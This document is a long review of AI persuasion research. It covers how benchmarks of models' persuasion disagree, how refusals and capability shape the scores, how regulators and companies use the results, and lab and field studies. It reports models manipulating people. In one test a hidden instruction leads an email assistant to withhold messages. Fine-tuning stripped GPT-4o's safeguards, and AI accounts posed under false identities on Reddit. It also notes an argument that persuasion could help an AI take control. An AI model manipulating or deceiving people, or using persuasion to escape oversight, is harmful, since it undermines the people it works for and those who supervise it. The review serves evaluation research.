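Here d is the difference between a model's ranks on the two tests. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. With fifteen models, a correlation of 0.25 means that a model's two ranks typically differ by 5.3 places (the root mean square of d), compared with 6.1 places if the rankings were unrelated. A model's rank on one test is therefore a poor predictor of its rank on another.

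The average correlation between tests was 0.25, excluding Mislead Debate, which was too unreliable to include. The 95% confidence interval for this average, allowing for the choice of models, was 0.00 to 0.50. The two most similar tests correlated at 0.73. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two tests and last on another.

Most of the agreement between tests is about which models are weak. The average correlation between tests was 0.35 among the ten models the team ran itself, because most tests ranked the smallest ones near the bottom. Among the five frontier models it was 0.00, with an interval of −0.16 to 0.19. That interval covers uncertainty from the choice of test items but not from the choice of models, so a different five could give a different result.

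### Why noise can't explain the disagreement

To measure each test's reliability, the team repeatedly split its items into two random halves and checked how closely the models' scores on the two halves agreed. Reliability, corrected for the shorter length of each half, was between 0.82 and 0.99 for eight tests and 0.74 for Mislead Debate.

Even two tests of exactly the same ability won't correlate perfectly if both are noisy. With reliabilities rₐ and r_b, the highest correlation to expect is:

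√(rₐ × r_b)

Reduce Meat and Benign Request are the least reliable of the eight tests, at 0.82 and 0.90, but noise would still allow a correlation between them of up to √(0.82 × 0.90) = 0.86. Dividing an observed correlation by this ceiling estimates what the correlation would be without noise. When the team did this for every pair, using the low end of each reliability estimate, the average correlation rose only from 0.25 to 0.29, well below the 0.7 or so that researchers often expect from two measures of the same thing.

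Noise could matter more among the frontier models. The reliabilities are for all fifteen models together, and it is easier to tell a very weak model from a very strong one than to tell five strong ones apart.

Changing the judge or persuadee made much less difference than changing the test. Using Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge hardly affected the MakeMeSay and Rationale rankings, but the old and new rankings for Benign Request correlated at only 0.73. With Haiku 4.5 as the persuadee, the correlations were 0.77 for Subjective Opinion and 0.83 for Benign Request.

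Reduce Meat was less consistent. It uses two simulated people, one easy to persuade and one hard, and the model rankings for the two correlated at −0.30. The pooled score is fairly reliable, but it seems to average two different measurements.

### When a low score means the model refused

The team scored refusals as zero because a model that refuses a task persuades nobody. Most models rarely refused. In seven of the 135 combinations of model and test, the model refused more than a quarter of the items, and six of these involved Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-OSS-120B. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every game of MakeMeSay, so its score of zero doesn't show how well it would have played.

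Leaving out refusals and empty responses raised the average correlation from 0.25 to 0.34. The increase is clearly larger than chance (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.14), but most of the disagreement remains.

This count includes only direct refusals. A model can also decline by writing something other than what the prompt asked for. This happened often in False Claim, where each model writes eleven paragraphs per question, one for each persuasion strategy. GPT-5.6-Sol almost never refused outright, but it corrected the false claim instead of supporting it in 64% of its paragraphs. Counting both kinds of refusal, the share of paragraphs refused ranged from 12% for EXAONE-4.0.1-32B to 84% for Claude Fable 5.1.

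When GPT-5.6-Sol did argue for the false claim, the persuadee gave the false answer 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across the models. Its overall score combines ability with willingness. If the paragraphs that decline the task never mislead the persuadee, then:

score = share of paragraphs that argue as asked × success rate of those paragraphs

GPT-5.6-Sol argued as asked 36% of the time and succeeded in 91% of those cases, so its overall success rate is about 0.36 × 0.91 = 33% if refusals count as failures. A model with the median success rate of 63% that declined only 12% of the time would score 0.88 × 0.63 = 55%. It would rank higher even though it is less persuasive when both models argue as asked.

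A model's rank on the False Claim test depended largely on how often it declined to argue as asked. The correlation between a model's score and the share of paragraphs in which it declined was −0.81. When the team scored only the paragraphs in which models argued as asked, the test's average correlation with the other reliable tests rose from −0.26 to 0.38.

The 91% may still overstate GPT-5.6-Sol's ability, because the model might have argued more often for claims that weren't obviously false, which the persuadee would also accept more easily. A fairer comparison would use only the combinations of question and strategy on which every model argued as asked, though there were so many declines that few combinations might remain.

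Researchers haven't agreed on how to treat refusals. Of the seven academic studies behind these tests, five don't mention them, one counts them as failed generations and one reports them as a separate safety result. Scoring refusals as zero shows how persuasive the model is in ordinary use, while leaving them out gives a better idea of what it could do for someone who got around its safeguards.

### How much of the score is general capability?

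A model needs to follow instructions and stay on topic before it can persuade anyone, so more capable models should generally get better persuasion scores. To see how much the persuasion tests measure beyond general capability, Dementaviciute and colleagues also tested all fifteen models on the benchmarks MMLU-Pro, which covers knowledge and reasoning, and IFEval, which covers instruction following. They standardised the two results and averaged them into a capability score.

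| Test | Rank correlation with general capability |
|---|---|
| Subjective Opinion | 0.90 |
| Rationale | 0.65 |
| Reduce Meat | 0.63 |
| Rewrite Text | 0.58 |
| MakeMeSay | 0.58 |
| Benign Request | 0.50 |
| MakeMePay | −0.04 |
| False Claim | −0.57 |

The model ranking from Subjective Opinion was closer to the ranking by capability score than to the ranking from any other persuasion test. More capable models ranked lower on False Claim because they declined the task more often.

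Two tests can therefore agree because both track capability, even if they have nothing else in common. A partial correlation removes this shared influence. If a and b are two tests and C is capability, it is:

(ρ_ab − ρ_aC × ρ_bC) / √((1 − ρ_aC²)(1 − ρ_bC²))

Subjective Opinion and Reduce Meat correlated at 0.56. Their correlations with capability were 0.90 and 0.63, and 0.90 × 0.63 is about 0.57, so the numerator of the partial correlation is almost zero. Capability accounts for all the agreement between these two tests.

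Controlling for capability can also reveal agreement between tests. False Claim and Reduce Meat had a raw correlation of −0.11 but a partial correlation of 0.39, meaning that among equally capable models, those that did better on one tended to do better on the other.

Across all pairs of reliable tests, controlling for general capability lowered the average correlation from 0.25 to 0.15, a larger drop than random orderings of the models usually produced (p = 0.01). The two benchmarks used for this control measure general capability only roughly, so some of the remaining 0.15 may come from abilities that neither covers.

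### Are rational persuasion and manipulation different abilities?

The five rational persuasion tests had an average correlation of 0.56 with one another. The three reliable manipulation tests had an average correlation of 0.03 with one another and 0.06 with the rational tests. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, was in the top two on four of the five rational tests and in the bottom two on all three manipulation tests.

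The split between rational persuasion and manipulation is tentative. It was one of eighteen ways the team tried grouping the tests, which also included by subject, by length of conversation and by what the persuadee had to give up. The difference had a p-value of 0.036 by itself, but 0.39 after correcting for the eighteen groupings. None of the other groupings was significant after the correction either.

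With only eight tests, a significant result was unlikely. There are 56 ways to divide eight tests into groups of five and three, so no such division can have a p-value below 1/56, or 0.018. The simplest correction for multiple comparisons multiplies this by eighteen, which gives 0.32. The team used a less strict correction, but settling the question would still take more tests.

The split between rational and manipulation tests may also come mostly from differences in capability and refusals rather than from how persuasion works. Controlling for capability shrank the gap between the two groups' correlations from 0.40 to 0.13, and excluding refusals shrank it to 0.16. The rational tests may rank models alike because most models attempt them and capable models do them well. Rankings on the manipulation tests may differ because different models refuse different tasks.

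*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) also found little consistency among manipulation tests. It tested six models in six simulated situations. In one, a seller answers a buyer's questions about a product that may be defective. In another, two agents divide 100 tokens according to how much each says it values them. The instructions ranged from forbidding manipulation to permitting it, and the study also varied the incentives and how much manipulation would help.

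Zaman and colleagues ranked the models by how much each one manipulated when it had permission. Among the first five situations, the rank correlation between pairs of situations averaged 0.055 and was negative for four of the ten pairs. With only six models, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.45, so the low average is stronger evidence than any single correlation. They conclude that models have no stable tendency to manipulate.

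The rankings probably differ partly because the tests score different things. The debate test measures success by how much a jury's beliefs change, while the sales test measures behaviour by the share of answers that are misleading or false. Two other scores, the share of tokens a model keeps back from a common pool and the bias in its private ratings of job candidates, don't measure communication. A model that keeps back many tokens could therefore give customers honest answers without being inconsistent about persuasion.

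The instructions also affected models differently. In the sixth situation, an assistant sorts a user's email, and a hidden instruction discourages it from passing on messages about a certain topic. Claude Opus 4.7 almost never held these messages back. When the prompt explicitly permitted manipulation, Llama 3.3 70B misdirected them 72 percentage points more often than other messages. GPT-5.5 held a few back when the prompt encouraged selfishness, but not when it explicitly permitted manipulation. A ranking made under one set of instructions might therefore not hold under another.

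### Measuring attempts instead of success

A test can also be designed to measure a model's willingness to persuade. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, told models to persuade a simulated user of a statement and recorded whether they tried. They counted a message as an attempt if it appeared intended to shape the user's beliefs or actions, regardless of how well it worked. The 600 statements ranged from harmless facts to calls for mass murder.

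Every model argued for the harmless statements. GPT-4o tried to argue for 59 of the 100 most harmful ones, but refused every time the researchers asked it to help directly with the same acts. Its safety training evidently covered helping someone commit violence much better than persuading someone else to commit it.

Kowal and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o to remove its safeguards. Its attempt rate across five categories of harmful statements rose from 48–91% to 93–100%. A low attempt rate therefore describes a model with its current safeguards, and someone who fine-tunes the model may be able to raise the rate.

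GPT-4o also labelled the attempts. Excluding plain refusals, its labels matched the majority verdict of three researchers 84% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.66. With other combinations of labeller and persuadee, GPT-4o's attempt rate on the harmful statements ranged from 56% to 74%. The labels were much less useful for grading how hard a model was trying. When the researchers told models to persuade at one of 100 levels of intensity, the labeller identified the level hardly more often than chance.

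In experiments with people too, changing how often models attempt manipulation may not change how well they succeed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* compares models explicitly prompted to manipulate with models given only a goal. The explicit prompts clearly changed how often the models used manipulative tactics, but often made no significant difference to the outcome. Counting manipulative tactics is therefore a poor substitute for measuring their effect, and a weak effect doesn't mean a model avoided manipulation.

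### Where recognition tests fit in

All nine tests in the comparison score something a model writes or says. Rationale and Rewrite Text use pairwise comparisons, but one of the two texts is the model's own. In the nine tests, models never judge which of two existing texts persuaded people, as they do in the tests on Winning Arguments. The comparison therefore can't show whether models that judge persuasion well are also persuasive.

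Recognition tests would avoid some of these problems. A model has little reason to refuse to choose between two old forum replies, so willingness should hardly affect its score. General capability may also matter less, since o3 and GPT-5.5 did little better on this task than much smaller models.

But scores that close together make a poor ranking. Dementaviciute and colleagues planned their sample sizes with a formula for reliability that also works here:

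reliability = variance between models / (variance between models + error variance)

Suppose models' true accuracies at picking the winning reply have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. On 807 pairs, each measured accuracy has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the reliability is 2² / (2² + 1.7²), or about 0.58. Reliability would be somewhat higher in practice because all the models judge the same pairs, and hard pairs lower every model's score. But at 0.58, it would be well below the 0.80 that the team required, and a low correlation with a writing test would be hard to interpret.

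### How regulators and companies use the scores

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for providers to meet their legal obligations. Its section on severe risks, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour in large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. It emphasises long conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect. Tests that use a single paragraph or a rewritten sentence cover little of this kind of manipulation.

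Providers that sign the code set measurable risk tiers, based mainly on a model's capabilities, and decide in advance how they will use those tiers to judge whether the model's risk is acceptable. The False Claim results show how a released model's score could mislead these providers. GPT-5.6-Sol looks like a weak manipulator on that test, but it succeeded more often than most models when it argued as asked.

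The code partly guards against this. Evaluators should have access to the model version with the fewest safeguards, and enough support to find refusals that artificially lower its capability score. Academic researchers usually have only the released version, so their scores may not meet that standard.

The choice of test could also affect whether a model gets an independent outside evaluation. Under the code, a provider can skip this evaluation if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. One condition is that it scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor differences. Because persuasion tests rank the strongest models so differently, whether a model meets this condition for manipulation could depend on which benchmark the provider picks. The risk is greatest when the two models have similar overall capability, because the condition also covers general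 benchmarks, and a clearly more capable model would score too high on those to qualify.

Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework. Under the current version, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and severe additional harm is likely to result. The company calls this threshold exploratory. Test results and expert judgement can trigger an alert before a model reaches it, and a model that reaches none of the framework's thresholds counts as an acceptable risk for release. The low correlations between persuasion tests are a reason to base such an alert on several of them.

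xAI relied on one. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the only measure of manipulation is MakeMeSay, with a Grok 3 Mini model as the persuadee. Grok 4.20 won 8% of games, compared with 13% for Grok 4. Because the game is simple, the company concluded that Grok 4.20's persuasive abilities don't pose a significant risk.

xAI tested the model before adding safeguards, which reduces the chance that refusals explain the low score. However, it doesn't report how many games the model refused, or how many it played in total, so the drop from 13% to 8% could be noise. The larger problem is the step from one game to manipulation in general. Among the fifteen models that Dementaviciute and colleagues tested, rankings on MakeMeSay, MakeMePay and False Claim had almost nothing in common. They recommend using several tasks that match the risk in question, and reporting refusals and general capability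 alongside the scores. For a claim about large-scale disinformation, which is one of the dangers xAI names, the tasks would need to include writing or defending false claims, and MakeMeSay includes neither.

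## Does a test score show that a model can change people's minds?

A pairwise test score doesn't show whether a model can change people's minds. Language models pick the winning ChangeMyView reply only about 60% of the time, yet in live text conversations they have been more persuasive than champion debaters.

A test score alone does not show that a model can change people's minds. A model that correctly picks the librarian's reply in the library example may not be able to write one as good. If it can, researchers still need to measure readers' opinions before and after they read the reply to see whether it changes their minds. Even if it does, it may not influence people outside a study, such as voters deciding on a library's budget.

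### From recognising persuasive text to writing it

The best argument for the first step is that persuading people requires predicting how they will react. A writer choosing whether to open with a statistic or a story needs some idea of which will work. *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Singh, Singla and colleagues, 2024) argues that a model that writes persuasively should therefore be able to judge how effective its own text is.

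They tested the same models on both tasks, using pairs of tweets from company accounts. The two tweets in each pair had similar meanings and came from the same account within 45 days of each other, but one got many more likes. In the comparison task, the model had to pick the more popular tweet, and they ran each pair in both orders. In the writing task, the model saw the less popular tweet and a few examples, and had to write a better version.

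A small Llama model, which the team had trained on all the tweet pairs, judged the rewrites against one another and against the original tweets. The team converted its verdicts into Elo ratings, which are Bradley–Terry strengths on a different scale. If one writer's rating is g points higher than another's, its chance of winning is:

1 / (1 + 10^(−g/400))

The less popular tweets had an average rating of 979, and the more popular ones averaged 1,357. The last column below is calculated by applying the formula to these ratings.

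| Model | Comparison, no examples (%) | Comparison, with examples (%) | Rating of its rewrites | Chance of beating the less popular tweet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 40.1 | 50.1 | 877 | 36 |
| GPT-3.5 | 44.1 | 51.5 | 1,092 | 66 |
| Llama 3 70B | 51.3 | 54.3 | 1,187 | 77 |
| GPT-4 | 53.1 | 56.2 | 1,213 | 79 |
| GPT-4o | 57.1 | 62.1 | 1,251 | 83 |

Singh and colleagues conclude that most models are barely better than chance at comparing tweets but much better at writing them. The gap is starkest for GPT-3.5, which did worse than guessing at comparison but usually improved on the original tweet when writing. Its comparison score of 44.1% may partly reflect unusable answers, because adding examples raised it to about 50%.

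The gap between the two abilities is smaller than it looks. The rewrites only had to beat a tweet that had already done badly, and GPT-4o would have had about a 35% chance of beating the more popular one. The judge had also learned what gets likes, and people can like a tweet without changing their minds.

However, all five models rank in the same order on both tasks, so those that are better at comparing tweets are also better at writing them. This supports a weak version of the first step, but general capability could produce the same pattern. Elaraby and colleagues also found no significant link between choosing arguments accurately and writing persuasive rationales.

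A model can also write well without being good at ranking other people's texts. It needs only one approach that works to write a good text, but to rank two texts it has to separate ones that may both be good and guess how a particular reader reacted to them. For example, a model could use figures on home internet access to make a strong case for libraries and still fail to identify which of two replies a stranger rewarded.

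Human professionals also seem to struggle to predict what will persuade people. Singh and colleagues examined more than 1,000 advertisements that marketers at a large company had released with a budget of over $10 million. Spending on an advertisement did not correlate significantly with how well it did. Budgets depend on more than expected persuasiveness, but some correlation would be likely if the marketers could tell which advertisements would work.

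### Does text that people find persuasive change minds?

Judges' opinions of a model's text are useful for the second step only if text that seems persuasive also persuades. Health campaigns have long assumed that it does. They show people draft messages, ask which seem most effective, and use the one rated highest.

*The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* (2007), a meta-analysis of 40 results, found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitudes. This is weaker support for the practice than it seems, because the correlation compares people, while a campaign needs to compare messages, and the correlation across messages can have the opposite sign.

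Suppose four people each read one of two messages:

| Reader | Message | Rating of the message | Change in support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 6 | 1 |
| 2 | A | 8 | 3 |
| 3 | B | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | B | 7 | 4 |

Across the four readers, those who gave higher ratings generally changed their minds more (the correlation is 0.6). But message A had an average rating of 7 and changed minds by 2 points, while message B had an average rating of 6 and changed minds by 3 points, so choosing the higher-rated message would have been a mistake.

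In 2018, the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe reviewed 151 pairs of messages. The message that people expected to be more effective was more effective in 58% of pairs, which he reported as not significantly different from chance. Language models do about as well on ChangeMyView pairs, so their low scores at least partly reflect a task that is hard for people too.

Judging which of two messages is more persuasive is hard, partly because different versions of a message usually have similar effects. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) puts the typical difference at a correlation of about 0.10, or a gap of about 0.2 standard deviations between the two groups of readers. If the effects follow a normal distribution, someone who read the better version has only a 56% chance of being more persuaded than someone who read the other.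 Two forum replies may differ more than two versions of a campaign message, because the replies were written by different people.

Differences between models may be easier to judge, because a model's win rate averages over many texts and some models write much better than others. To find out, researchers would have to check whether the models with the highest win rates also change readers' minds the most. *This House Debates AI* (2026) compares a language model with human experts in formal debates and finds that raters' own opinions tended to shift towards the side they thought had won. Like other evidence about individual readers, this doesn't show that the highest-rated debater changed the most minds. The model won 51.2% of its debates and scored higher than the humans on clarity and confidence, but about the same on convincingness.

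Measured changes in attitude are a better guide than opinions about a message, even when the goal is to change behaviour. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* draws on 317 studies of 22 kinds of message variation and finds that the relative effectiveness of messages was very similar whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour.

### AI against skilled human persuaders

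Hackenburg and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that models can change minds in an experiment. Across their four experiments, unrestricted AI systems were more persuasive than every type of human persuader, including the elite debaters described earlier. Participants weren't told whether they were talking to a person or an AI, so the AI's lead didn't depend on its reputation.

Champion debaters may be more used to persuading judges than ordinary people, so the team also hired 19 professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm. A typical canvasser had held about 10,000 canvassing conversations. The canvassers got the topics a week in advance and earned £140 an hour. They shifted opinion by 6.9 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group that chatted with an AI about something neutral. The AI systems shifted opinion by 5.9 points more than the canvassers did.

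The fourth experiment measured behaviour. After the conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the firm had raised more than £800,000. Canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 by 21.3 pence. People may be much harder to persuade when more than £1 is at stake.

Counts of factual claims support the idea that the AI won mostly by supplying more information. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation when unrestricted, and about 12 under the limits on message length and speed that erased its lead over coached debaters. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. However, this is a correlation between groups, and the restriction changed speed and length together, so neither result isolates the effect of the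 claims.

The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims did. Participants could hardly tell when their partner was wrong, as the correlation between the partner's share of inaccurate claims and the participant's feeling that the partner had lied was only 0.05.

The human persuaders lost to the AI even when they did not compete mainly on facts, where an AI has the advantage. In 71% of human conversations, the persuader reported relying more on stories, shared values or attentive listening than on information. The AI led these persuaders by 6.0 points, and they were no more persuasive than the ones who relied on information.

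### Why an earlier review found a tie

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, found almost no difference between models and people. They combined 12 results from seven studies with 17,422 participants, using Hedges' g. This is roughly:

g = (average for AI − average for humans) / standard deviation

The combined g was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. For comparison, the AI's 5.9-point lead over the canvassers would be a g of about 0.24 if the ratings Hackenburg and colleagues collected had a standard deviation of 25 points.

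The review covers older models because its search ended in May 2025. Five of the 12 results are for GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and the newest model is Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Seven come from single written messages, where a model has much less room to supply information. Two of them measured how effective people thought the messages were, which may be a poor guide to their actual effect. Hackenburg and colleagues also told their models to use the strategy that earlier research had found most persuasive, so they were testing the models near their best.

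The review's 12 results vary more than chance is likely to explain, but they are too few to show why. Hölbling and colleagues found no significant difference by model type, conversation format or topic when they examined each factor separately. All three factors were significant when the team combined them in one statistical model, in which conversations were much more persuasive than single messages. But the same analysis ranks GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 as more persuasive than GPT-4 and its variants, which is hard to believe, and the team warns that the analysis may be fitting noise.

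### The covert experiment on ChangeMyView

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on ChangeMyView itself. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they used AI-powered accounts to reply to 1,061 posts and counted the deltas. The forum's users had not consented to the experiment and didn't know that it was happening or that a machine had written the replies. The researchers planned to tell them only after it ended.

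The abstract *Can AI Change Your View?* reports that the system wrote 16 possible replies to each post, and an LLM judge chose one in a knockout tournament. The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three groups. In the first, the models saw only the post. In the second, they also received the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a different model had guessed from their Reddit history. In the third, a version of GPT-4o trained on past winning replies wrote the replies.

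| Who wrote the reply | Replies that earned a delta (%) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Models with the poster's personal details | 18.0 | 13–25 |
| Models with only the post | 16.8 | 12–23 |
| GPT-4o trained on winning replies | 9.0 | 5–14 |
| Human users | 2.7 | 2–3 |

These results cover only 478 posts because the team left out posts that the posters later deleted. Posters who keep their posts up may be more open to persuasion. If the three groups were of similar size, the AI accounts earned about 70 deltas. Even if none of the deleted posts would have produced a delta, the success rate would be about 6.6%, still more than twice the human rate.

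Some of this success came from deception. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) reports that the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. A researcher had reviewed every comment to keep out harmful or unethical content. The university's ethics committee had approved the study, but the researchers scrapped it after a backlash.

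The deltas therefore measure a mixture of honest persuasion and manipulation, and the totals don't show how many depended on a false identity. Repeating the experiment to find out would mean deceiving more people. The results are still relevant to misuse, since someone running a covert campaign would have no reason to avoid lying.

The experiment also used recognition of persuasive replies to help produce them, though probably with limited effect. A reply had to win four rounds to win a 16-reply tournament. If the best reply had a 60% chance of winning each round, it would win 13% of tournaments (0.6⁴), compared with 6% if the system chose at random. The abstract doesn't compare the tournament with random choice, so the judge's contribution is unknown.

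### Why do models persuade better than they recognise persuasion?

Part of the contrast comes from how researchers score the two abilities. They score recognition tests out of 100%, regardless of how well people would do, but usually compare a model's persuasiveness with that of people. The AI accounts on ChangeMyView failed more than 80% of the time and still did several times better than the human users. If people also struggle to predict which messages work, as O'Keefe's review and the marketers' budgets suggest, a model could score 60% on a recognition test and still match or beat them, while easily beating them at persuasion.

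Noisy labels widen the gap, because a sound judgement can be marked wrong on the basis of one poster's verdict, while an experiment with thousands of participants averages out individual differences. However, noise doesn't explain why models and people respond in opposite ways to new content.

Differences between the models explain little of the gap between judging and persuading. GPT-5.5 recognised winning replies at most about 59% of the time, even though it is newer than the OpenAI models that Hackenburg and colleagues used as persuaders. GPT-4o was one of those persuaders and also wrote some of the replies in the Zurich experiment, but without examples it picked the more popular tweet only 57% of the time.

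In a conversation, a model can find out why someone holds a view and respond to their objections, an advantage that a test with two fixed texts can't capture. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes an earlier study with 19 models, in which conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than single messages, depending on the model. But back-and-forth isn't essential, since the Zurich system did well with replies that it had chosen before the poster responded.

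The volume of information is probably the most important difference. In a recognition test, the model can't add any facts, so it can't use its main advantage as a persuader. Chen and colleagues found that models were less likely to accept replies with more new content, while Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds. A model can evidently persuade people with a method that it underrates when judging.

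A model may not need to know that a persuasion method works, because the researchers chose the method. They told every model in the attitude experiments to provide information. For the donation experiment, they switched to a prompt about what individual donations achieve, because earlier research had found that information-heavy conversations were less effective at getting people to take political action. Much of the judgement about what persuades people therefore came from the prompts. Someone who wanted to use a model to persuade people could copy them, so a low recognition score is little evidence that a model would be hard to misuse.

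### Does persuasion in experiments carry over to ordinary life?

The first argument that test scores do carry over to real persuasion is the size and variety of the effects. Models have changed opinions on policy, raised real money and won deltas from people who didn't know they were in a study. Simon notes that before recent elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, conversations with an AI changed voters' preferences more than traditional video advertisements do. The newsletter Import AI (2026) concludes from the results of Hackenburg and colleagues that society has to decide what to do with the technology, and that putting off the decision is itself a choice.

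There is little sign so far that people protect themselves by dismissing anything they know an AI wrote. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and were persuaded more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to persuade a machine. People may defend their views harder on subjects they care about.

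Persuasion measured in experiments may not carry over to real campaigns, because experiments pay people to listen. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) looked for effects in the American midterm elections of November 2026 and found almost none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of the spending but lost badly, and the polls had underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. When one campaign used chatbots to text voters, only 1.7% replied, and 10–20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more.

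The reply rate is the most useful of these figures. The AI's immediate effect was 12.9 points among the participants whom Hackenburg and colleagues later surveyed again. Suppose a campaign texts a million voters, 17,000 reply, and each of those has a full conversation and shifts by 12.9 points. The average shift over all million voters would be 0.017 × 12.9, or about 0.2 points. A very persuasive chatbot can therefore have almost no effect on an election if few people talk to it.

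The other election evidence is weaker. In the experiments, the AI's advantage appeared in long conversations full of facts, which an AI-generated advertisement can't hold. Polls also miss for many reasons, so they couldn't reliably detect a shift of a fraction of a point in either direction. Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations, in which none of the five campaigns gained a real audience. That supports the argument about reach, but it doesn't show whether the messages would have persuaded people who read them.

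Most effects also fade. Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 of the participants for their opinions again five to ten months after the conversations about policy. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Participants in the donation experiment got a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave. In the texting example, a lasting shift of 1.9 points among those who replied would average 0.03 points across all million voters.

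Simon argues that persuading people is easy compared with getting their attention. Simon cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That saving would be worthwhile for a campaign but would hardly transform campaigning.

Linch agrees that experiments overstate what AI does in the world today. Linch places current systems somewhere between an average person and an average professional when every form of social influence is counted, including building relationships and shaping what a group takes for granted. But Linch thinks experiments may understate what the models could do, because researchers can't ethically let them lie. As evidence, Linch points out that GPT-4o's arguments reached about the 78th percentile when OpenAI's graders rated them, while the covert accounts on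 ChangeMyView reached the 98th.

Those two percentiles measure different things. OpenAI's figure is the chance that one AI reply gets a higher rating than one human reply. The Zurich figure compares the AI's average success rate with individual users' averages. Averages vary less than single replies, so a writer who usually beats a random reply by a modest margin can still rank above nearly every other writer. Some of the gap between 78 and 98 would appear even if the model had been equally persuasive in both studies, though lying may have added to it.

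The disagreement is therefore mostly about the future. In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026), Linch argues that AI could soon be more persuasive than the best human persuaders, and that this could help an AI system take control from people. Weak results from campaign texts don't rule that out, because an AI might need to persuade only a few people in important positions, and they might already be talking to it at work. The experiments don't show that it is likely either, since they tested conversations between strangers that typically lasted 14 minutes or less.

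Repeated contact could matter more than the current evidence on either side suggests. Someone who uses the same assistant every day already gives it the attention that campaign chatbots struggle to get. A small effect might build up over hundreds of conversations, or it might wear off as people learn to discount what the assistant tells them. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated contact among the questions for future experiments.
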